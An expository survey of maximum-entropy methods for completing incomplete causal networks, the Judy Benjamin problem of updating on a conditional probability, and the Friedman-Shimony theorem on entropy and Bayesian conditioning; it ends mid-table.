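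Each cause multiplies the odds of C by 9, or adds 2.20 to the log-odds, whether or not the other cause is present. This is a general result. Let $r_{ab}$ be the probability of C in the row for the combination (a, b), and attach one multiplier to each figure from the study of A and one to each figure from the study of B. The derivative for each row then has the form

$$P(a,b)\left[\ln\frac{1-r_{ab}}{r_{ab}} + \lambda_a + \mu_b\right] = 0.$$

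The factor P(a, b) cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{r_{ab}}{1-r_{ab}} = \lambda_a + \mu_b.$$

This is the form of logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes in which each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The studies don't show whether the causes strengthen or weaken each other, so the method assumes that they do neither on the log-odds scale. Other assumptions also fit the studies. For example, the noisy-OR formula assumes that each cause can produce the effect independently, and it gives a different table.

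The effect of this assumption depends on how common the causes are. If A and B each had probability 0.1 and the studies found the same figures, the solution would be 0.925 with both causes, 0.675 with one and 0.258 with neither. The last two figures are fairly secure, since every admissible table has a value between 0.667 and 0.778 for one cause and between 0.247 and 0.259 for neither. But people with both causes would be so rare that the studies would allow any value from 0 to 1 for them, so the 0.925 would come entirely from the assumption. The studies would look the same even if A and B were two drugs that cancel each other out.

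Ingleby and West (2003), in *Casual influence coefficients*, developed a similar local method. They observed that experts can usually give the probability of an effect given a single cause easily, and they used these probabilities as constraints on the full table. Unlike the global methods, theirs applies maximum entropy locally to the effect. They calculated exact tables and examined a conjecture about the exact solution for any number of causes.

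With more causes, the single-cause figures may also be inconsistent with each other. For three independent causes, each with probability 1/2 and the same study results as before, maximising entropy gives C a probability of 0.99 when all three are present, 0.81 with two, 0.19 with one and 0.01 with none. A fourth such cause is impossible, because each study found that its cause raises the probability of C by 0.4, and four independent causes with probability 1/2 can raise it by at most 0.375 each on average, however C depends on them. A modeller with four such figures would find that the maximisation has no solution. That would be useful to know, since it would mean that the causes are not independent or that some of the studies' numbers are wrong.

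The same approach works with experimental results. If researchers had assigned A at random and left B at its usual frequency, their figure for C would again be an average of two rows. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* extends sequential maximisation to such results and proves that the solution still has the exponential form.

The sequential method also works with continuous causes. In the example from Sun and colleagues, where global maximisation split the cause into two bell curves, the sequential method gives the cause a single bell curve, and the probability of the effect rises or falls smoothly along an S-shaped curve. *On causally asymmetric versions of Occam's Razor and their relation to thermodynamics* (2007) calls conditional distributions of this type the simplest non-trivial ones. These distributions maximise the entropy of each variable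 given the earlier ones, subject to its average and the averages of its products with the earlier variables. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) describes how to use them to infer the direction of the arrows from data, by preferring the direction in which the simple forms fit best. The earlier work reports some encouraging results, which give a little support to the idea that real effects often have this form. However, a method that works reasonably well for choosing arrows could still be wrong about a particular row.

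### Independence as an extra constraint

Another way to stop effects from distorting the probabilities of their causes is to keep the single global maximisation and add the network's independencies to the knowledge base. Gerald Garside, Paul Rhodes and Dawn Holmes took this approach in the 1990s. They began with trees, where the maximum entropy distribution satisfies the independencies even if they are not added.

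Maximising entropy is intractable in general, so the first concern was computing time. Garside and Rhodes showed that for a tree of yes-or-no variables with missing entries, the time and memory needed can be kept proportional to the size of the tree. Holmes and Rhodes then dealt with trees whose variables can have more than two values and any number of branches.

Trees are easy because a single pass from the last effects back to the root is enough. For each value of a variable, one works out the greatest entropy available further down the tree. If a row is missing, each of its values gets a probability proportional to 2 to the power of that entropy. In the burglary example with u = 0.9, the call has an entropy of 0.469 bits if the alarm sounds and 1 bit if it doesn't, because the second row is unknown. The probability of the alarm is therefore

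$$\frac{2^{0.469}}{2^{0.469}+2^{1}} = 0.409,$$

which is the global answer. The calculation is fast, but it doesn't remove the influence of the daughter's reliability on the alarm.

An inverted tree has its arrows the other way round: each variable has at most one child but can have many parents. The parents of a common effect should be independent, and here the modeller must say so. For two causes, the condition is

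$$P(A,B)\,P(\bar A,\bar B) = P(A,\bar B)\,P(\bar A,B),$$

which is not linear in the unknown probabilities. If P(A) and P(B) are both known, the condition simplifies to a fixed value for P(A, B) and the difficulty disappears. It returns when either of them is missing.

Markham and Rhodes extended the method of multipliers to conditions like this in networks of any shape. Their algorithm assigns a multiplier to each known probability and each independence, then updates the multipliers in turn until all the constraints hold. The algorithm finds only stationary points, where small changes leave the entropy almost unchanged, so one must still check whether such a point is the highest maximum. The modeller must also supply some independencies between variables that are not parents of the same effect. Markham later found a simpler version that treats part of each independence condition as a known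 number during the update. For complete networks, this version seems to need only the independencies between parents, although he proved this only for certain loops.

Markham tried the methods on thirty complete networks, and every method gave the same distributions as ordinary Bayesian network calculations. This is good evidence that the algorithms work on such networks. But only one distribution satisfies both the tables and the independencies of a complete network, so these tests could not show whether the methods fill gaps well. For incomplete networks, he suggested starting the algorithm from different points to see whether it finds different solutions.

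In *On Filling-in Missing Conditional Probabilities in Causal Networks*, Paris (2005) showed that the results of Garside, Rhodes and Holmes follow easily from general principles that maximum entropy satisfies, provided that the solution is unique. Garside, Rhodes and Holmes had assumed uniqueness, but Paris showed that it can fail even in inverted trees. He proposed a different rule for filling gaps that does not have this problem.

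A simple inverted tree shows how two solutions can arise. A machine has two independent switches, A and B, and a display that shows one of ten digits. If one switch is up and the other is down, the display always shows 0. Nothing else is known. When the switches match, the digit is uncertain and adds entropy, so maximising entropy favours making them match more often. Because the switches must be independent, this requires both to favour the same position. There are two equally good solutions, one where each switch is up with probability 0.80 and one where each is up with probability 0.20. Both have an entropy of 3.70 bits, compared with 3.66 bits when each position has probability 1/2.

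Nothing in the knowledge base distinguishes up from down, so returning either solution would be arbitrary. Averaging the two solutions would restore the symmetry but make the switches correlated. The sequential method gives each switch a probability of 1/2 of being up and makes all ten digits equally probable when the switches match. For this kind of gap, it is clearly better than adding independence to a global maximisation.

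### Information that arrives in the wrong order

The sequential method ignores what the modeller knows about effects when it fills in the probabilities of their causes, but sometimes that knowledge is relevant. Suppose Mr Holmes knows that his daughter calls on 90 per cent of the days when the alarm sounds, and his phone records show that she calls on 20 per cent of all days. The alarm can't sound on half of all days, because she would then call on at least 45 per cent of all days. The second figure is the overall probability of a call rather than its probability given its parent, the alarm, so it falls outside the class of knowledge bases that Lukasiewicz considered.

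Janzing's version of the method allows such statements. At each step, it maximises the entropy of the cause within the limits that all the constraints imply. Here the alarm can sound on at most 0.2/0.9 = 22 per cent of days, and the method gives it this probability because it is the admissible value closest to 1/2. The alarm then accounts for every call, so the probability of a call without an alarm has to be zero. Global maximisation gives the alarm a probability of 0.136 and a call without an alarm a probability of 0.090, which seems far more reasonable.

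The sequential method ignores effects only while filling in the tables, so the finished network can still be used to reason backwards from an observation. With u = 0.9 and no phone records, the method gives the alarm a probability of 0.5. If Mr Holmes then receives a call, ordinary conditioning raises this to 0.45/0.70 = 0.64. An online essay, *deriving probabilities from causal diagrams*, makes a related distinction using a coin toss that decides the colour of a marble. Interfering with the process that produces the marble should not change the probability of heads, though seeing the marble may.

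Statements about variables that have no arrow between them also cause problems. In one of Janzing's examples, two variables are independent according to the network but always have the same value according to the knowledge base. The first gets a probability of 1/2, so no independent second variable can always match it. Both conditions hold only if both variables are certain to be true or both are certain to be false, and the knowledge base gives no reason to choose either.

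Less extreme statements can make the answer depend on the order of the variables. If two independent pumps run simultaneously 60 per cent of the time, each must run at least that often. Whichever pump comes first gets a probability of 0.6, and the other must then run all the time. The network has no arrow between them, so either order is allowed. Maximising entropy globally, with independence as a constraint, does better here because it gives both pumps the same probability, 0.775. Lukasiewicz's proof that the order makes no difference applies only when each statement is about a variable given its parents.

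The direction of the arrows matters even when there is only one statement. Suppose the modeller knows only that 90 per cent of people with a disease have a particular symptom.

| | Arrow from disease to symptom | Global maximisation | Arrow from symptom to disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(disease) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| P(symptom) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| P(disease given symptom) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

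In a complete network, a modeller can reverse this arrow and recalculate the tables without changing any probability. Some modellers draw arrows from symptoms to diseases because this suits the questions doctors ask. When the tables have gaps, the direction of the arrows changes the results, so the sequential method is appropriate only if the arrows represent causes. Lukasiewicz points out that the result also depends on which variables the network includes and which values they can have.

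The variables in a feedback loop have no causal order, so *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* treats them as one compound variable. In the doorbell example, the method starts with whether Anna and Kilian hear the bell, then finds the joint probabilities of who answers, and then deals with anything that happens as a result. Effects outside the loop still can't change the probabilities inside it.

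A modeller who doesn't know the causal order may prefer global maximisation for that reason. Schramm and Fronhöfer (2005), in *Completing Incomplete Bayesian Networks*, see an advantage in maximum entropy's ability to complete a distribution without a graph, since drawing one can take a lot of work. They looked for ways to combine the two approaches and studied several variants of maximum entropy on two kinds of incomplete network. They also found limits to one of the update methods.

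## Learning a conditional probability: the Judy Benjamin problem

When a modeller changes the value of P(B given A) and minimises divergence, the probability of A falls. If A is a cause of B, the modeller can prevent this by determining the probability of A first and then holding it fixed. But a conditional probability can also connect two facts when neither causes the other, and then the modeller has no causal order to follow. Philosophers have argued about one such example, the Judy Benjamin problem, since 1981.

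### The lost patrol

Van Fraassen took the character Judy Benjamin from the film *Private Benjamin*. In his problem, she and her patrol are on the Blue side in a war game and are lost. The map shows Blue territory and Red territory, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. She radios her own headquarters and describes the patrol's movements. The duty officer replies that he doesn't know whether they have strayed into Red territory, but that if they have, the probability is 3/4 that they are in its headquarters area. The radio then fails. What probability should Judy now give to being in Blue territory?

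Her probability of being in the headquarters area, given that she is in Red territory, must change from 1/2 to 3/4, a divergence of 0.189 bits. The odds formula multiplies the odds of Red by 2 to the power −0.189, or 0.877. The probability of Red therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.467, and that of Blue rises to 0.533. The final probabilities are 0.351 for the Red headquarters area, 0.117 for the Red Second Company area, and 0.266 for each Blue area.

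The calculation is the same as for Mr Holmes's alarm, with Red in place of the alarm. If q is the officer's probability for the headquarters area given Red, Blue gets these probabilities:

| q | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Blue) | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.667 |

Every message except one that gives even odds makes Blue more probable. Van Fraassen remarked that Judy seemed "to indulge in wishful thinking", since the more likely she is to be near the enemy's headquarters if she is in Red, the more confident she becomes that she is safe.

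### The case for one half and the case against

Most people think the message should leave the probability of Blue at 1/2, which gives the Red headquarters area 3/8 and the Red Second Company area 1/8. Grove and Halpern report that van Fraassen put the question informally to many seminars and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly gave this answer. They were presumably philosophers, and nobody seems to have controlled how he worded the question.

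Strößner and Hahn (2023), in *How Well Do Humans Learn Conditional Probabilities?*, ran a more careful experiment on a related question. In one of their stories, Pierre's friend Maria is equally likely to have gone on a boat trip or a bike trip, and he expects her to be late for dinner either way. He then learns that she will probably be back in time if she went by bike. Participants rated how his belief that she would be on time should change, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 0.54, which is in the right direction. In a reversed story, Pierre expected her to be on time and learned that she would probably be late if she went by bike, and the average was −0.39. But these averages include only the 57 of 117 participants who met the inclusion criteria. Most of the others had failed reading checks. With everyone included, the second average was −0.02. The stories also told participants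 that the two trips remained equally likely, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have held that probability fixed without being told to.

The popular answer has a stronger argument in its favor than its popularity. Grove and Halpern ask what Judy should do if she knows in advance that the officer will announce some odds other than even, but doesn't know which. Every such message would raise her probability for Blue, so it seems she could raise it before turning on the radio. This conflicts with the reflection principle, which requires a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after hearing the evidence.

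The officer might also have said something that lowered the probability of Blue, such as that he had ruled Blue out, but this need not restore the average. *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* (McCutcheon, 2020) proves that the average is still too high if headquarters finds it no easier to rule out a large area than a small one. This seems a mild assumption.

The argument on the other side came from Peter Williams, who wrote to van Fraassen about the original paper. Suppose the officer had told Judy that if she was in Red, she was certain to be in the headquarters area. He would in effect have told her that she was not in the Red Second Company area. Ordinary conditioning removes that area and leaves three equally probable ones, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. Anyone who accepts this but keeps Blue at 1/2 for every other message has to accept that it would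 stay at 1/2 for odds of 999 to 1 and jump to 2/3 for certainty. Van Fraassen added a footnote saying that this argument might be the beginning of the further justification that minimising divergence needed.

Williams's argument is a serious problem for the view that messages of this form can never affect Blue. It gives much less support to 0.533, since many different smooth curves run from 1/2 at even odds to 2/3 at certainty. Bovens accepted the argument in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty* (2010), where he examined the case of certainty and concluded that Judy's probability should change, but he later retracted the analysis, as Eva and colleagues note.

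### Other measures of distance

Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986), in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*, turned Williams's observation into a requirement that an updating rule agree with conditioning when the officer is certain. They then found two other measures of distance that meet the usual standards. Minimising either one gives Jeffrey's rule where that rule applies, and seems as good a way to stay close to one's old beliefs as minimising Kullback-Leibler divergence. However, the three measures give different answers to the Judy Benjamin problem.

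Eva and colleagues point out that infinitely many measures agree with Jeffrey's rule, and they derive formulas for four of them. The Hellinger distance adds up squared differences between the square roots of the old and new probabilities. The chi-squared measure adds up squared differences divided by the old probabilities. The inverse Kullback-Leibler divergence swaps the two distributions, so that it measures how far the old one departs from the new one. The formulas give these probabilities for Blue:

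| Measure | Odds 3:1 | Odds 7:1 | Odds 99:1 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Chi-squared | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.667 |
| Inverse Kullback-Leibler | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Williams's argument makes the jump in the last row awkward. At certainty, the inverse divergence is infinite for every admissible distribution, so Eva and colleagues use conditioning there. They also mention more complicated measures that would make Red more probable.

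Someone who accepts Shore and Johnson's axioms has a reason to choose the first row. Grove and Halpern find such axioms plausible but not compelling, and they take Judy's case to show that axioms alone can't justify an update rule. The differences at 3:1 are small, and few practical decisions would depend on whether the probability of Blue is 0.517 or 0.556. The more important disagreement is about whether the message should change that probability at all, which can't be settled by comparing distance measures.

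### What headquarters believes

Van Fraassen treated the message as an instruction to Judy to set her conditional probability to 3/4. Grove and Halpern treat it as a true statement about what headquarters believes. Judy can then condition on the message as an ordinary event, provided she has probabilities for what headquarters might believe.

They suppose that headquarters has some probability for each of the four areas, and that Judy starts with a uniform distribution over all the ways these four numbers can add up to 1. Under this distribution, the probability headquarters gives to Blue is independent of how it divides Red between the two areas, so Judy learns nothing about the former from hearing the latter. If she trusts headquarters, meaning that her own probability is always the average of what she thinks headquarters might believe, her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever odds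 the officer announces.

This holds even when the announced probability is 1, because Grove and Halpern take that to mean only that the probability is within some tiny, unspecified distance of 1. Headquarters might still give the Red Second Company area a tiny probability. Grove and Halpern argue that hearing such an announcement is different from learning that the area is impossible, and that Williams confuses the two in his argument.

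Grove and Halpern list several assumptions that the proof needs. The officer must always report this particular conditional probability, whatever else he knows, and Judy must trust him. The uniform distribution is the most questionable assumption, because it depends on which numbers Judy chooses to describe headquarters' beliefs. A distribution that is uniform over the four probabilities is not uniform over their squares, or over the probability of Red and the two conditional probabilities within Red and Blue. McCutcheon adds that the distribution is unrealistic, because it makes headquarters over 390 times as likely to give Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001. We would expect a probability near zero whenever headquarters had good evidence that the patrol was in Red.

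The probability Judy should give to Blue depends on the evidence behind the officer's figure. Suppose headquarters also began with equal probabilities, and its only evidence was Judy's description of the landscape. If she had mentioned tall aerials, which are three times as likely to be visible from the Red headquarters area as from anywhere else, headquarters would give that area 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. If she had mentioned dry ground, which is a third as common in the Red Second Company area as elsewhere, headquarters would give that area 0.1 and each of the others 0.3. The officer would announce 3:1 in both cases, but the probability of Blue would be 1/3 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Judy should adopt whichever figure applies, but she can't tell which from the officer's words alone.

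McCutcheon tried to average over many such histories with a simulation. Four poker players, one for each area, start with the same number of chips and win hands at random. Their shares of the chips represent headquarters' beliefs as evidence arrives, and a player who runs out represents an area that headquarters has ruled out. McCutcheon looked at moments when the Red headquarters player held about three quarters of the two Red players' chips. In runs of 75,000 hands, the two Blue players held an average of 0.527 of all the chips. In runs of 250,000 hands, which correspond to a better-informed headquarters, they held 0.492.

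So the answer can be above or below 1/2, depending on how much evidence Judy expects headquarters to have. When one of the Red players was out, the Blue players' average share was 0.664 in the shorter runs and 0.653 in the longer ones, slightly below Williams's 2/3. McCutcheon explains that a small region is easier to eliminate than a large one, so surviving raises its probability more. For example, a player who has 2 per cent of the chips when you leave has a better than 2 per cent chance of winning if you come back later and hear only that nobody has been knocked out. He concludes that there is no canonical solution. His simulation is itself only one model of how evidence arrives, which supports his conclusion.

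### Holding the condition's probability fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2011), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. Judy applies it to three cells, giving Blue territory a new probability of 1/2, the Red headquarters area 3/8 and the Red Second Company area 1/8. The proportions inside Blue stay as they were. The philosopher Richard Bradley had already proposed a rule of this kind, called Adams conditioning, which changes P(B given A) and keeps P(A) fixed.

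This gives the popular answer because the probability of Blue is one of the inputs. According to McCutcheon, Jon Williamson accused Douven and Romeijn of begging the question, and they replied that recording an intuition can't beg a question. Their reply is fair if they want only to describe what Judy should do once she has judged the message irrelevant to Blue, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether the message is irrelevant.

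Douven and Romeijn answer Williams by denying that learning "if A, then B" always amounts to conditioning on "not-A or B". In their example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, so she tells Sarah that if it rains tomorrow, they can't have their drinks there. Conditioning on "no rain or no drinks" would make rain less probable, even though Sarah has learned nothing about the weather.

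Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah has learned not just the conditional but also that something would stop them from sitting inside if it rained, and this obstacle is independent of the weather. When she conditions on the obstacle as well, the probability of rain doesn't change. This is much like Hunter's solution to the party puzzle, which was to represent how C would respond to the other guests. The reply explains why the probability of rain should stay fixed, but it doesn't carry over to Judy, because an area of the map is not a response to being in Red territory.

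McCutcheon's sharper objection is that if the probability of the condition must stay fixed, the result depends on the officer's wording. The officer can report that Judy is not in the Red Second Company area by saying that if she is in Red, she is certainly in its headquarters area. Red then stays at 1/2, so Blue is 1/2. He can also say that if she is not in the Red headquarters area, she is certainly in Blue. The Red headquarters area then stays at 1/4, so Blue is 3/4. Both statements exclude the same area, so they should have the same effect. Conditioning on either one gives Blue a probability of 2/3.

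Douven and Romeijn accept that the condition's probability should change in some cases. In another of their examples, a jeweller has been robbed and shot, possibly by two different people. Kate thinks Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, she becomes more confident that Henry is innocent of the robbery. To handle such cases, they add weights to the Hellinger distance, so that some probabilities resist change more than others. In one calculation, the condition's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.71, 0.28 or 0.13, depending on whether the states in which the consequence is true have a weight of 1, 5 or 100. They offer no rule for choosing the weights and suggest that doing so may be an art.

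Eva and colleagues wanted a single rule and argued for the inverse divergence. Their idea is that Judy should choose, among the distributions that fit the message, the one that she expects to be most accurate according to her old probabilities. With the logarithmic score, if a is the old probability of Red and a′ the new one, the expected loss is

$$-a\ln a' - (1-a)\ln(1-a') + \text{terms that depend only on } q.$$

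This is smallest when a′ = a, so Red stays at 1/2. All four measures in the table are f-divergences, a large family whose members all agree with Jeffrey's rule. Eva and colleagues use earlier theorems to show that the inverse divergence is the only f-divergence that a strictly proper score yields in this way. A score is strictly proper if people always expect their own probabilities to score best. With the Brier score, the same procedure would raise Blue to 0.556.

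The argument is neat, but it relies on Judy assessing accuracy with her old probabilities, which she has just been told to abandon because they make the two Red areas equally likely. Eva and colleagues also accept that the rule is not enough on its own. Suppose a scientist learns that one of her hypotheses makes an experimental result probable, when she had thought it made the result improbable. She should become more confident in the hypothesis if she strongly expects the result, and less confident if she expects it not to occur. They therefore require, before minimising, that when P(B given A) rises, P(A) must rise if P(B) was already above 1/2, fall if it was below 1/2, and stay the same if it was exactly 1/2.

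*Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals* (Günther and Trpin, 2022) shows that this requirement goes wrong in simple cases. Bob expects his friend Laura to perform a rain dance tomorrow, and learns that she will perform it if it is sunny. The requirement would make him more confident of sunshine. Similarly, if Judy had started with a probability of 0.6 for the kind of area that the message favours, she would have to become more confident that she was in Red, although the message still doesn't indicate whether she is. The requirement also fails to determine how far P(A) should move. Minimising the inverse divergence would leave P(A) unchanged, so there is no best solution when P(A) must rise but may rise by any amount, however small.

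Vandenburgh (2020), in *Conditional learning through causal models*, argues that the causal structure connecting A and B determines whether the probability of A should fall, stay the same or rise. In a well-known example of a rise, Harry sees Sue buying a ski outfit and then hears that if she passed her exam, her father will take her skiing. He becomes more confident that she passed. McNamara (2024) cites this case against the view that learning a conditional always makes its condition less probable. Eva and colleagues had answered that Harry should condition on both the outfit and the conditional, which together make a pass more probable. Both sides agree that Harry should become more confident that Sue passed, and an explicit model of exam, holiday and outfit would give that result without a special rule for conditionals.

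### Defences of the entropy answer

Lukits (2014) defends 0.533 in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem*. He argues that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports maximum entropy, though one would expect it to favour its opponents, and that they misapply assumptions about independence. The popular answer does assume independence, since Judy has to think that the message would be equally likely whichever territory she was in, and the story doesn't say so. But the lack of justification for this assumption is not evidence for the particular dependence that minimising divergence introduces.

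Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, tries to make sense of that dependence. As Eva and colleagues describe his view, minimising divergence is justified if Judy assumes that the officer has left out no relevant information, an assumption Vasudevan calls a "brand of epistemic charity". McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, examines the example that led Vasudevan to this view and offers another that supports the inverse divergence. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the story, because the radio gives out during or just after the message and an officer with more to say could not have said it.

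The counting argument for maximum entropy suggests a different story in which 0.533 would be right. Suppose an aircraft drops a thousand soldiers at random over the four areas, and exactly three quarters of those who land in Red land in its headquarters area. On average, about 53.3 per cent of the soldiers will then be in Blue, because a 3:1 split in Red is unlikely when each soldier is equally likely to land in either of its areas, and it is less unlikely if fewer soldiers are in Red. But Judy's officer was reporting what he thought about one patrol, not a coincidence among random landings, and presumably he thought it because of something she had told him.

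According to Eva and colleagues, Leendert Huisman has argued that the rational response is to have no precise probability for Blue. This is an honest way to deal with an incomplete story. But the message by itself is compatible with every probability for Blue from 0 to 1, and if Judy kept that whole range, she would lose the information that made her start at 1/2.

### Entering a reported figure in a model

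A modeller who revises a network is often in Judy's position, but usually knows more about the source of the new information. Suppose a model gives a disease a probability of 0.1, and gives a symptom a probability of 0.5 in people with the disease and 0.1 in people without it. A new study of patients with the disease finds that 90 per cent have the symptom. If the modeller enters only this figure and minimises divergence from the original model, the probability of the disease falls from 0.1 to 0.071. This fall is unjustified, because a study that recruited only patients with the disease provides no evidence about how common it is.

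The solution is to enter P(disease) = 0.1 as well. Eva and colleagues prove that once the probability of the condition is fixed, every measure in their large family gives the same distribution, so the choice between them, which takes up much of the literature on Judy Benjamin, no longer matters. In this example, the symptom's overall probability rises from 0.14 to 0.18 and nothing else has to change.

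But the modeller shouldn't do this automatically, because the same reported conditional probability can require different updates. Suppose a disease has two equally common types and a total probability of 1/2, and the report "if the patient has the disease, it is type 1" sets the probability of type 1 given the disease to 1. If a test has ruled out type 2 in this patient, conditioning is correct and the probability of the disease falls to 1/3, as in Williams's argument. If researchers have instead reclassified all the type 2 cases as type 1, the disease is as common as before and its probability should stay at 1/2.

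Other figures in the model can also force a change. If clinic records establish that 14 per cent of all patients have the symptom, the new figure of 90 per cent is incompatible with the rest of the old model. The modeller could keep the probability of the disease at 0.1 and lower the probability of the symptom without the disease from 0.1 to 0.056, or keep the symptom's probability without the disease at 0.1 and halve the probability of the disease to 0.05. Minimising divergence would give a compromise between the two. The modeller should instead change only the figure for healthy people if it was one doctor's guess and the figure for the disease came from a national registry.

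## Whether divergence minimisation agrees with Bayesian conditioning

Conditioning requires an event, which is a set of outcomes. "The roll is odd" is an event because it picks out the faces 1, 3 and 5, but "the expected roll is 5" is not, because it could be true or false whichever face turns up. Judy Benjamin's message is not an event either, for the same reason. To condition on such a statement, a Bayesian must first enlarge the space so that each possibility specifies both the outcome and either the message or the properties of the die.

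Writers disagree about whether maximum entropy or Bayesian conditioning is the more general method. Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, presents Bayes' rule as a special case of entropy updating. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024), by contrast, treats maximum entropy as Bayesian inference with a special prior that favours high-entropy frequencies. If conditioning in the larger space also gave the maximum-entropy answer with an ordinary prior, all the arguments for conditioning would support maximum entropy too, but a theorem from 1971 makes that agreement very unlikely.

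### The Friedman-Shimony theorem

Suppose someone knows only that a die has six faces, and gives each a probability of 1/6. She is about to hear the expected roll. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony asked what she must believe now if conditioning on each value she might hear will give her the maximum-entropy distribution for that value, $p_i = x^i/Z$.

By the law of total probability, her present probability for any event is the average of the probabilities she would have after each possible message, weighted by how likely she thinks each message is. Averaging over the messages must therefore return 1/6 for every face, and 1/3 for the event that the roll is 1 or 6. But for any value of x,

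$$x + x^6 - (x^2 + x^5) = x(1-x)(1-x^4),$$

$$x + x^6 - (x^3 + x^4) = x(1-x^2)(1-x^3).$$

In each line the two brackets have the same sign, so both differences are positive unless x = 1. When x ≠ 1, faces 1 and 6 together are therefore more probable than 2 and 5 together, and more probable than 3 and 4 together, so their combined probability is above 1/3.

| Expected roll announced | 3.5 | 3 or 4 | 2.5 or 4.5 | 2 or 5 | 1 or 6 |
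|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(roll is 1 or 6) | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.402 | 0.499 | 1 |

Every message except 3.5 raises this probability, and 3.5 leaves it at 1/3. The average can equal 1/3 only if she gives the other messages total probability zero, so she must be practically certain beforehand that the expected roll is 3.5. For the same reason, Judy would have to be certain that the officer would announce even odds.

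Friedman and Shimony's original proof required one of the possible values to equal the mean, so it did not cover an ordinary die, which has no face with 3.5 spots. Shimony (1973) removed this restriction in *Comment on the interpretation of inductive probabilities*. He treated the average over messages as a function of the number on the face. Each message other than 3.5 contributes a curve whose slope keeps increasing, so the average is also such a curve and cannot take the same value at three different points. The argument works for any numbering with at least three different values. With two outcomes, no difficulty arises because the mean determines the distribution.

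The result caused a small dispute in the *Journal of Statistical Physics*. Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, replied that it revealed no inconsistency and instead showed that Jaynes's method agrees with Bayes' equation. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, stood by the criticism and called the difficulty "verging on inconsistency". There is no contradiction, since a person who is sure of 3.5 satisfies every requirement. But she began with no information about how the die was made and ended up with an extremely strong opinion about it.

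A modeller could answer this objection by saying that the equal probabilities were only the starting point of a calculation and that nobody believed them. There would then be no earlier opinion that the probabilities after each possible message should average to. This is a fair description of much gap-filling, but a modeller who accepts it can no longer claim that maximising entropy extends conditioning.

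### Conditioning on long sequences

Skyrms (1985), in *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization*, defended that claim by constructing a larger space in which the two methods agree. As Yu explains, this space consists of all $6^N$ sequences of N rolls, each equally probable, and "the expected roll is 5" becomes the event that a sequence's average is very close to 5. Conditioning on this event discards the other sequences. As N grows, the share of each face in the remaining sequences approaches its maximum-entropy probability.

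This is the counting argument again, now in the form of conditioning. Short sequences give other answers:

| Rolls, averaging exactly 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.075 | 0.146 | 0.268 | 0.461 |
| Limit | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |

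Skyrms's space satisfies the conclusion of the Friedman-Shimony theorem rather than refuting it, because if all sequences are equally probable, nearly all long ones have an average close to 3.5. The probability that 100 rolls average 5 or more is less than one in a billion billion. Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1986 that the agreement therefore holds only in a degenerate model, which concentrates all its probability on a single value of the mean, and that maximum entropy is thus not an extension of conditioning.

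Assigning equal probability to all sequences also treats the die as fair and the rolls as independent. Someone who does this and then learns that the average was 5 concludes that a fair die produced a very unlikely run, whereas most people would conclude that the die was loaded.

### How sure to be about an unfamiliar die

Arthur Hobson had responded to the theorem in 1972, before Skyrms wrote. He proved that the same conclusion follows in a much wider class of cases, provided that the background information treats all the trials alike and does not link one trial to another. He thought the conclusion reasonable. He regarded inductive predictions, even those with probability one, as "only the best predictions possible on the basis of the given data", so that if the die turns out to be loaded, the data were incomplete.

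Shimony replied that someone who knows only that the die is a cube with numbered faces does not know where its centre of mass lies. If the centre is closer to one face, the die lands more often with the opposite face up. The positions that leave the long-run average at exactly 3.5 take up little of the die's volume, perhaps none. Someone who claims to be acknowledging ignorance should therefore not give all the other positions a total probability of zero, as Hobson's conclusion does.

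His other point is that maximising entropy over whole sequences makes the rolls independent, even though information that does not mention a connection between them does not exclude one. Assuming independence prevents any learning from experience. Shimony notes that only one of the rules of inductive reasoning studied by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap makes repeated trials independent, and Carnap rejected it.

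Yu describes a different space that avoids the near-certainty. Each element is a possible loading, meaning a probability distribution over the six faces, and all loadings are equally probable. Grove and Halpern had used this kind of space for Judy. Each face still has a probability of 1/6 on a single roll, but an expected roll of 5 or more now has a probability of 1 in 120, which is low but not absurd.

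The loadings with an expected roll of exactly 5 form a region with five corners. One corner is a die that always shows 5. The other four are dice that show only 6 and one of 1, 2, 3 or 4, in the proportions that make the mean 5. Conditioning on an expected roll of exactly 5 gives new probabilities equal to the average of the five corners.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
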